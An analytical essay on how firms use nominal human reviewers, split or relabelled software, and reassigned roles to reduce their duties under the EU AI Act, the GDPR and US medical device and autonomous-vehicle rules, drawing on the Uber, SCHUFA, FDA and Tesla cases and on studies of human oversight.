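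Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

The judgment and the fine seem to concern different stages of a similar process. The regulator penalised blocks that nobody reviewed, fining Uber about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover by the calculation in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The appeal court examined permanent closures that staff had formally reviewed. So the fine is a poor guide to what a company would pay for using nominal reviewers, and it may even encourage companies to add them. The Dutch authority had already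 addressed this risk in its 2025 draft guidance, which, according to PPC Land, would require reviewers to use their power to overrule the algorithm when warranted.

No published document shows that Uber set up the Krakow team to avoid the GDPR. A company has ordinary business reasons to check fraud alerts, since it earns nothing from a wrongly blocked driver. Uber used the team's work as a legal argument once drivers sued, so the setup seems to have had the effect of avoiding a rule, at least until the appeal court asked for evidence.

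### Clinicians and decision-support software

US medical device law offers developers an exemption that depends openly on a human reviewer. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and often reviews before sale. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

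- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It is intended to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

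Software that fails the first criterion does not qualify for the exemption, even if a clinician is involved. A program that reads a scan is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every result. If the radiologist reads the scan, which exempt software may not do, and the program only turns the written findings into a summary and a proposed diagnosis, the FDA may now choose not to regulate the program.

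A developer can meet the fourth criterion with labelling and a display of reasons, because the criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software lets a clinician do. Its wording does not require anyone to measure whether clinicians read the reasons.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026, mostly in developers' favour. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation failed the third criterion, while software that gave a list of options could pass. Covington observes that this seemed to require a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. The old guidance thus encouraged developers to add options that made the doctor look more like the decision-maker without helping the patient. The FDA still reads the statute the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is appropriate and the software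 meets the other criteria.

The FDA took a similar approach to some risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare two of the agency's examples. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside FDA review. The same software needs review if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. They point out that the guidance does not define where the line falls between the two. Developers also depend on the FDA's decision not to enforce its requirements, which it can reverse without any change in the law.

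The 24-hour example reflects a concern that a doctor who must act at once may have no chance to check a recommendation, however clear the explanation. Under the revised guidance, the FDA considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it assesses whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation. These factors are a more realistic test than a job title or a formal power to overrule, although Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

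The FDA also asks for less detailed explanations than before. It wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Both views seem reasonable, since a busy doctor won't read ten pages on an algorithm but may not be able to find its mistakes from a one-paragraph summary.

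*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person who is supposed to be good at what an algorithm does badly, and expect to get the strengths of both. But a person working with a machine forms a new system with its own problems. The person may lose skills, trust the machine too much or have too little time to intervene.

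Crootof and colleagues want legislators to say what the human in a decision system is for, because correcting errors, taking responsibility and treating someone with dignity require different powers. They also want the law to regulate the person and machine as a single system, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors. They take no position on whether decisions should be left to machines. Yew and colleagues draw on this work to argue that a company can sometimes avoid medical device regulation by having a professional receive the software's output.

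*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) cites a growing body of research showing that physicians are poorly prepared for the burden of overseeing medical AI. Price concludes that oversight relies too much on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

A developer that designs software to meet the four criteria is using an exemption that Congress created, which alone is not evidence of bad faith. Showing doctors the basis for a recommendation can make a tool safer, but whether it does in a given hospital depends on how the doctors use that information, which the exemption doesn't require anyone to check.

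### The supervising driver

California's rules on autonomous vehicles cover technology that can drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Companies that test such vehicles need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must report collisions and each time the automation was disengaged. A car that always needs a supervising driver is classed as driver assistance and is outside these rules.

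Uber relied on this distinction when it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without a permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued publicly that the rules did not apply because the cars, like Teslas using Autopilot, could not drive without a person monitoring them. California's DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and got a California permit in March 2017.

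Uber said openly that it intended to stay outside the permit rules. It argued that having drivers, an ordinary safety measure, changed the car's legal class. It had not added them for that purpose, since companies with permits also used them. The permit cost only $150, so the reporting duties or the precedent probably mattered more to Uber than the fee.

A fatal crash in Arizona later undermined the assumption that a person whose job is to monitor a machine will do it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A California permit would also have allowed a single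 driver, who could have been just as inattentive, so the car's legal class did not cause the death.

Tesla made a similar classification argument with a better factual basis. In late 2020, its lawyers wrote to the DMV that its city-driving feature was a Level 2 system, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. They expected the feature to stay at Level 2 on general release. Meanwhile, Elon Musk was telling the public that full autonomy was close. According to a DMV note, a Tesla engineer said on a call in March 2021 that Musk's claims did not match the engineering reality. The lawyers seem to have described accurately what the cars could do, while Tesla overstated it in its marketing.

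In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In February 2026, the DMV dropped a threatened 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The decision led Tesla to change how it described the product but left the product in the driver-assistance class. Tesla had also used that class for a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area from July 2025, with employees in the driver's seat and an ordinary charter permit.

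The federal safety regulator looked at the drivers themselves. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars because the regulator thought Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers engaged. For a legal class that depends on supervision, whether drivers stay engaged is more relevant than the product's name, and camera and steering data can help determine it.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

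These cases show what firms asked of reviewers. Experiments can show whether people who do have time and authority correct a machine's mistakes.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found little evidence that people could perform the oversight the policies expected. He argued that such policies also make faulty tools look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show that the planned oversight works, before they start using it. His evidence came mainly from older tools such as criminal risk scores, so it is best read as an account of past practice.

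The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a large experiment closer to the AI Act's main uses. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions were less gender-biased with the fair system, though participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

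One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A recruiter comparing two plausible candidates can't tell that the system has ranked men higher in 500 similar comparisons. Someone has to examine the decisions together to detect the pattern.

Wilson and colleagues found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants screened CVs across 1,526 scenarios with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The participants were not recruiters filling real vacancies, and 90% is the top of the range, so the effect at an actual employer could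 be quite different in size.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. The trial was small, and stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find it harder to stay alert for rarer ones.

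Other studies found people correcting or outperforming the algorithm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge.

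Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Reviewers seem more likely to correct an error when they learn something new about the person than when they reread the software's inputs. In the two field studies, the reviewers had information that the algorithm lacked. Child welfare staff knew what the caller had said, while the score came from administrative records, and the judge had information from the hearing. Participants in the hiring experiments mostly had the same kind of material as the AI. The studies are very different, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the Amsterdam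 court's reasoning about the driver whom Uber had interviewed.

### Records that reveal nominal review

The employer with 10,000 applicants might give one recruiter a 40-hour week to approve the 9,800 rejections. That leaves 14.7 seconds per applicant, which is about twelve times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim but still too short to read most applications.

Very different ways of working can produce the same average. The recruiter could spend three minutes on each of 600 borderline applications, which takes 30 hours, and under four seconds on each of the other 9,200. The average would still be 14.7 seconds, but only the 600 applicants would get a real review, and the rest would get a nominal one. An authority therefore needs records of the time spent on each case, along with other records.

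| Record | Sign of nominal review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | A few seconds each, or approval in batches | Averages hide a mix of careful and instant decisions |
| Access to the file | Decisions without opening it | The reviewer may open a file and not read it |
| Override rate | Close to zero over thousands of cases | An accurate tool leaves little to override |
| Contact with the person | No interview or chance to reply | Contact after a final decision changes nothing |
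| Reversals on appeal | Appeals often succeed | Few people appeal, and they may have the strongest cases |
| Planted errors | The reviewer misses most of them | Reviewers may be more careful if they expect a test |

The override rate is the easiest figure to misread. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,800 applicants, a recruiter who catches half of the 196 errors and makes no mistaken overrides has an override rate of 1%. If the software is wrong about only ten people, an equally good recruiter overrides it five times, a rate of about 0.05%. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Setting a target for the rate would be worse, since a manager could meet it by telling recruiters to reverse a few rejections at random.

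An employer could test whether a recruiter actually reviews the software's rejections by planting errors, such as 20 strong applications that the software appears to have rejected. A recruiter who catches half of such errors has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20, so missing them all would be strong evidence that the review is nominal. The test costs little and measures the reviewer's performance rather than the software's.

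Firms usually hold these records, and some already collect them for other reasons. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PXDX cases they had handled, and those scorecards later exposed the practice. A firm that expects a dispute might prefer not to keep such data. That would protect the firm if the authority had to prove that a review was nominal, but it would hurt a firm that had to prove its reviews were meaningful. In Amsterdam, Uber lost on three drivers because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

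## Can a workflow be split or relabelled so that no part counts as high-risk?

Instead of adding a reviewer, a vendor can change the software's description or split the software into parts, then argue that no part matters enough to be high-risk. Suppose the vendor of the applicant scorer sells it as four modules: a parser that turns each CV into a table, an extractor that lists the applicant's skills, a model that computes a match score from 0 to 100, and a cut-off that rejects everyone below a set score.

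The AI Act itself answers some versions of this argument, but the answers to most of the others are in the Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding.

### Calling the tool procedural or preparatory

If a system passes the Article 6(3) filter, neither its provider nor its deployers have any high-risk duties. The filter rests on the idea that such a system does not materially influence a decision, meaning it has no effect on the decision's substance and so none on its outcome. The filter does not cover AI in regulated products. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each of the filter's four conditions.

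| Condition | Examples that can pass | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents under fixed headings, marking exact duplicates, flagging incomplete forms | Scoring, evaluative ranking, hiding documents, labelling them "useful" or "less useful", suggesting next steps |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text, linking conclusions to the evidence | Offering a substantially different answer |
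| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading, comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases, rating the staff |
| Preparatory task | Indexing, searching and linking files, showing the relevant legal provisions | Recommending or evaluating something in the particular case |

The visa example shows why even the label "useful" is too much for software meant to stay outside the high-risk category. An officer with 40 documents and 20 minutes will start with the ones marked useful and may never reach the rest. The software has then chosen much of the evidence, even though it hasn't decided the application. The Commission regards such a label as a value judgement about data that matter to the decision, and it treats scores and rankings the same way.

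The Commission distinguishes between improving completed human work and reviewing it. If a recruiter has written up an interview, software may make the text clearer or point out that two paragraphs contradict each other, but it must not change the candidate's legal or economic position. A tool that changes "reject" to "invite" therefore fails this condition, even if inviting the candidate is the better decision.

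Vendors of hiring software will probably find the preparatory condition the most attractive, because "pre-screening" sounds preparatory and happens before a recruiter reads anything. But timing alone does not satisfy the condition. The Commission also considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final choice, and it expects the output to have very little effect on the assessment that follows. Software may perform procedural tasks, by contrast, during the assessment as well as before it.

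Search tools are hard to classify because a recital to the Act lists searching among the preparatory tasks, yet almost every search tool ranks its results. If a recruiter types "payroll, Lyon" and reads the first 50 of 900 results, the order determines who has a chance, much as the match score did. The visa example excludes systems that rank "in a manner that evaluates". That wording would allow sorting by date, but it is unclear whether it allows ranking by relevance. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate, and relevance ranking seems a likely example.

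### The profiling exception

Under an exception in the AI Act, profiling systems stay high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. AI is always automated and a CV is full of personal data, so a hiring vendor can really only dispute whether its software evaluates anyone.

According to the European Commission, an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Customs software that rates a consignment from its container number, route and payment method is not profiling either, because it evaluates goods, whereas a match score clearly evaluates a person.

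The exception also protects people other than applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares hiring decisions with past ones to find departures from company policy. It could meet the pattern-detection condition, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interviewed the applicants.

This rule is blunt. Software that guesses which language an applicant prefers for emails evaluates a personal preference, so it might stay high-risk, if it counts as recruitment software at all, even though nobody could lose a job over it. But the rule also means that an authority does not have to argue with a vendor about how much a score influenced a recruiter. That benefit seems to justify the bluntness in hiring and credit, where almost every useful tool evaluates people.

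### Dividing the score among modules and agents

A vendor could go further and split the score itself. One tool might count the skills that an applicant shares with the job advert, another the years of relevant work and a third the similar job titles, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The vendor can say that each tool only counts things. The employer then adds the three figures in a spreadsheet and rejects totals below 18, so an applicant with 7, 6 and 4 misses by one point.

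Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems count as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The stated aim is to prevent circumvention "by system design". Under paragraph 90, a module with a narrow procedural task therefore loses its filter exemption if it belongs to such a combination.

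Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory module connected to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines a case. Booking software that receives only the names of people recruiters have already chosen should qualify. The CV parser does not qualify while it feeds the match score, but it would if the employer used it only to fill in a contact database.

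The legal basis for this is less clear. The Act defines an AI system but sets no boundary between one system and the next, so the Commission is filling a gap. A single vendor that sells all three counting tools with instructions for adding up the results would have a weak case. Three unrelated vendors would have a better one, because paragraph 75 concerns components that someone has configured for a listed use, and here the employer did that, not the vendors. The combined system should then be high-risk, but these paragraphs do not settle which company is responsible for it.

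Where Annex III of the Act lists uses by public authorities, it also covers systems that others use on their behalf, so a welfare office cannot take its eligibility software out of the high-risk category by hiring a contractor to run it. But an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, as the law requires, acts on its own behalf, and the Commission would not class its system as high-risk law enforcement software.

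AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions and often call other tools, make the boundaries harder to draw. Paragraph 75 covers agentic systems if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 has no such condition, so on a literal reading, no component of an interconnected system, such as an agentic one, can use the filter. An interview scheduler that works alongside a ranking agent could then be both exempt under paragraph 76 and high-risk under paragraph 90. The Commission probably means the condition in paragraph 75 to apply to paragraph 90 too, but the final text should make that clear.

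An agent may also split the workflow itself, without a designer choosing the split. An employer might ask a general-purpose agent to find ten good candidates, and the agent might decide on its own to parse, compare and rank the CVs. The provider has to classify the agent before selling it, when this workflow does not yet exist, so the classification depends on whether the agent's intended purpose includes hiring.

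### SCHUFA: when preparing a decision is the decision

The closest precedent is a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a decision that two companies had divided between them. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay what they owe, and supplies them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

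OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case (C-634/21) to the Court of Justice.

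Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score was fully automated, but SCHUFA argued that it only prepared the bank's decision. A bank employee could take part in the decision to refuse, so that decision might not be solely automated. If both points held, Article 22 might apply to neither company.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include acts that affect a person in many different ways, and found that such scoring is profiling. It judged the effect on the person from the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. An agency therefore makes an automated decision when a customer "draws strongly" on its score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

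The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape Article 22's conditions and safeguards, and it would not owe OQ the information about the logic involved that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but generally could not provide it, because it does not know how the agency arrives at the score. In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to this information in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). People can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and a company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

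The SCHUFA judgment does not define how strongly a credit agency's customer must rely on a score before the score itself counts as an automated decision. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score meets the threshold. The answer is less clear for a lender that passes low scores to an employee, who then refuses 60% of the applicants. The agency's legal position also depends on how customers use its scores, so it may differ from one customer to the next, and the agency does not see their files.

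SCHUFA made use of this uncertainty immediately. In a statement on the day of the judgment, it said that most customers had described the score as important but not generally the only deciding factor, so the large majority could go on using it without changing their processes. But the Court's test is whether a lender draws strongly on the score, which a lender can do while considering other factors. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the finding about low scores on which the Court relied. It is poor evidence of how lenders decide, because customers had a reason to describe the score as one factor among several: this would keep both them and SCHUFA outside Article 22. SCHUFA later announced a simpler score with twelve criteria that consumers can check, which addresses OQ's complaint about secrecy, though the judgment may not have been the main reason for the change.

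German legislators tried to give scoring a firmer legal basis. Article 22 of the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions, and Germany already had a provision on scores, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section 37a, which would have expressly permitted credit scoring but banned the use of certain data, including home addresses, social network data and bank account transactions. The bill lapsed with the early election of February 2025.

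SCHUFA's argument would be even less likely to succeed under the AI Act. Annex III lists establishing a person's credit score as a use in its own right, so an AI system that does this is high-risk whatever the bank does with the score, and the profiling exception rules out the filter. The judgment is more relevant to a vendor that has split its score into three counts. It suggests that the Court would consider what the parts do together, which is also the approach in paragraph 75. But the parallel is incomplete, because the Court was closing a gap that mostly does not exist under the AI Act. Somebody has duties under the Act for any tool that scores people, so a gap opens only if firms split the evaluation across tools in such a way that no single tool performs it.

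A hiring vendor is in a similar position to SCHUFA. An employer that interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores draws strongly on the vendor's score, so computing the score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The main difference is that SCHUFA scored people from its own data for its own business, whereas a hiring vendor usually processes data on the employer's instructions.

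### Excluding high-risk uses on paper

A vendor can also keep the system whole and exclude the high-risk use from its intended purpose. Under paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, the European Commission would accept this only if all the provider's materials consistently exclude that use.

Suppose the vendor sells a general document assistant that can also compare CVs. Prohibiting its use for hiring in the terms of service has no effect if a sales video shows the assistant drawing up a shortlist. The assistant should fall outside the high-risk category if there is no such video and every document clearly excludes hiring. Selling the original scorer "for organising applications only" does not take it out of the category, because organising applications by predicted performance is still a listed use.

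Providers have a textual objection to this approach. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. The Commission could answer that a provider that advertises a tool for everything has specified every use as intended. This is convincing for sweeping advertisements, but less so for a provider that says very little about what its tool is for.

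The draft is lenient in another respect. It requires providers to use consistent wording but not to build technical barriers, so an assistant that ranks CVs well on request can stay outside the high-risk category as long as none of the provider's materials promotes that use. The European Parliament and Council were stricter about sexual deepfakes when they amended the Act in 2026. Since 2 December, a provider may not market a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, even if its stated purpose is something else. A similar test for hiring would have brought nearly every general-purpose assistant into the high-risk category, since most can rank CVs.

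A provider normally has to give documentation and technical access to a customer that turns its tool into a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, a written exclusion also removes this duty if it clearly specifies that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

Some narrow purposes take a system out of the high-risk category, and they can be very close to a listed use. According to the European Commission, a model that assesses companies for loans is outside the credit category, even when the lender also assesses the owner who backs the company's loan. Tracking a suspect by matching their gait against a database counts as biometric identification, but following someone by their red scarf does not, because the system uses no biometric data.

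### Safety components

The Commission's draft makes a provider's written purpose less decisive for listed uses, but the 2026 amendments give it more weight for AI in regulated products. A component still counts as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. Under recital 7, however, the safety function depends on the purpose "as determined by the provider". Building AI into a regulated product is not enough to give the AI a safety function.

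In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that sends the nearest car to each caller does not, because its purpose is to shorten waits. If purpose were the only test, the manufacturer could take the door software out of the high-risk category by describing it as a way to improve passenger flow, without changing the product.

Article 6(1b) applies the failure test even to convenience software, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by relabelling its product. If the door software fails, the doors may injure someone, whatever the manual calls it. Engineers can check for that risk with an ordinary fault analysis, which makes the test harder to manipulate than a description of purpose. The amendment therefore gives providers less freedom than recital 7 alone suggests.

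It is less certain whether the category covers software whose failure would damage only property. The definition of a safety component refers to the safety of "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A manufacturer could argue that convenience software is outside the category if its failure would wreck the lift's motor but hurt nobody.

The amendments also narrowed the product route's other condition, that the product needs an outside assessment. A product no longer meets this condition if it needs the assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference that does not affect either. Osborne Clarke had observed in June that the Commission interpreted the condition broadly in its draft guidelines, which would cover more products than businesses may have assumed. The draft predates the final amendments, so the Commission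 will have to revise at least some of its guidance on this condition.

### Fixed rules and frozen designs

The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A recital excludes systems that carry out rules defined solely by people. An employer's program that adds five points for a degree and three for each year of experience is therefore outside the Act.

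Wrapping a model in such rules, however, does not remove the inference. If the match score passes through a rule that adds five points for local applicants and another that rejects totals below 70, the system still infers a score from each CV. Under paragraph 75, the model and the rest of the workflow would also count together. A vendor could go further by training a model on past hiring decisions, copying its learned weights into a fixed points table and then discarding the model. The table would look like a rule written by people, but a model helped define it, so the exclusion seems not to apply. An authority would have trouble noticing, since a points table does not show where its numbers came from.

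A firm can rely on the grace period without redesigning anything. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, such as the one launched in November 2027 in the earlier example, stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawyers were at first unsure which systems this covered. The law firm Slaughter and May read the provisions as still protecting only systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the original start date, which would have made the delay much less useful for new products. The draft guidelines also give that date. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted instead refers to the date when Chapter III, the high-risk chapter, begins to apply. Parts of that chapter have different dates, so the wording is imprecise, but for Annex III systems it most naturally means 2 December 2027.

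It is less clear how much a vendor may alter a system without losing the exemption. Recital 39 keeps further units exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", while the article removes the exemption only after "significant changes". A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But an exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case there is no plan to compare the change with. Retraining the scorer on a new year of applications could therefore count as a significant change or not.

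A vendor might combine the grace period with a split by leaving its 2027 scorer unchanged and, in 2028, selling a separate extractor that feeds the scorer much better data. Formally, the old system would not have changed. But if an authority applied the reasoning of paragraph 75, the scorer and the extractor would form one system with a new design, and the exemption would end. The Commission does not address this combination in those paragraphs, and vendors that want to keep improving their products have a strong incentive to try it.

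### The four hiring modules, alone and together

The table classifies each module as if the vendor sold it separately for use in recruitment.

| Module | Likely classification alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parse CVs | Exempt | Turns unstructured data into structured data |
| Extract skills | Exempt if it copies what applicants wrote, high-risk if it infers abilities | Inferring "good negotiator" from a job history evaluates the person |
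| Compute match score | High-risk | Scores applicants and profiles them |
| Apply cut-off | Probably not an AI system | Follows a rule that people set |

The module that rejects people is the one least likely to be an AI system, and the score leads to a rejection only when something acts on it. Classifying the modules separately therefore misrepresents the workflow.

Together, the modules form one high-risk system under paragraph 75, because their joint output decides who reaches a recruiter. The parser and the extractor lose their exemptions as long as they feed the score. Selling the modules under four names or in four contracts does not change what they do together. The vendor's best remaining argument is that it never intended customers to connect the modules, but that would be hard to defend if the score needs the extractor's output to work.

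To really remove the score, the vendor would have to drop both the model and the cut-off. It could keep the parser and an extractor that only copies, and show their results in a table next to the original CV. If the job requires a nursing licence, the employer can use a fixed rule to exclude applicants who lack one. If that leaves 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants, recruiters would need 300 hours to read their files at three minutes each. As long as recruiters read the original CVs, changing an AI output would make little difference to anyone's chances. If they read only the table, an applicant could still miss out on an interview because the parser missed a qualification.

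An employer that cannot spare 300 hours could pick 1,000 of the 6,000 applications at random and read those in 50 hours, with no software evaluating anyone. Few employers would probably accept this, since they pay the vendor for the evaluation. Both the licence rule and the lottery would also count as automated rejections under the GDPR, so an employer that left the AI Act's high-risk category this way would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

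## How do firms use role assignments and separate companies to shed AI duties?

A firm can also change which company is responsible for its software without changing the software itself. Because providers have most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, every company in a supply chain has a reason to prefer another role. Other rules depend on whom a company works for, where it is based, how large it is, or whether the borrower it assesses has formed a company. Changing one of these facts on paper often costs less than redesigning a product.

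### How provider duties move under Article 25

A company that did not build a system can still become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official online edition of the amended text, lists three ways in which this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
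- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that this cooperation includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor has no such duty if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

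That exception is oddly drafted because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original vendor. On a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk uses would no longer have to cooperate but would remain the provider. A court would probably reject that reading, because legislators can hardly have wanted to keep a vendor responsible for a use it had forbidden.

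Companies that supply a model, tool or component for someone else's high-risk system have a lighter duty, which is to agree in writing with the provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. This duty has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, and Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds it unclear whether such suppliers still owe this help. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

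The European Commission said in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of all three triggers. Until those appear, companies have little official help with the second trigger, substantial modification. Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment.

Schnurr applies the Act's definition to a retailer that buys a tool for scoring job applicants, which has been assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider, unless the vendor's assessment anticipated them. Milder changes are harder to classify, such as using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, retraining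 it each year on recent applications, or changing the weights and the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. Changing the settings doesn't alter the code or the training data, but it does change who gets interviews.

### Narrow purposes and long prompts

A vendor can influence who later becomes the provider by choosing the scope of the first assessment, before any customer uses the system. Schnurr describes this scope as a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess the system later. If the vendor's assessment of its scorer covers all jobs, yearly retraining and adjustable weights, the vendor has to test all of these and stays responsible for them. If the assessment covers only warehouse jobs, the vendor has less to test, and a customer that also scores drivers may take over the provider's duties.

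A vendor can also have an honest reason to state a narrow purpose. If it has tested its scorer only on warehouse applicants, it should tell customers so, and a customer that ignores the warning creates a new risk. But a vendor can use the same wording when it expects customers to go beyond the stated purpose and wants them to be responsible when they do. Large employers can probably negotiate a wider scope, since a tool that exposes them to provider duties is worth less to them, while a small employer may never read the page of the manual that states the limit.

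Schnurr also points out that the Act does not seem to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original vendor. A general-purpose provider with thousands of customers may be unable to see what they do with its model. The duties can therefore pass from vendor to customer without either company knowing.

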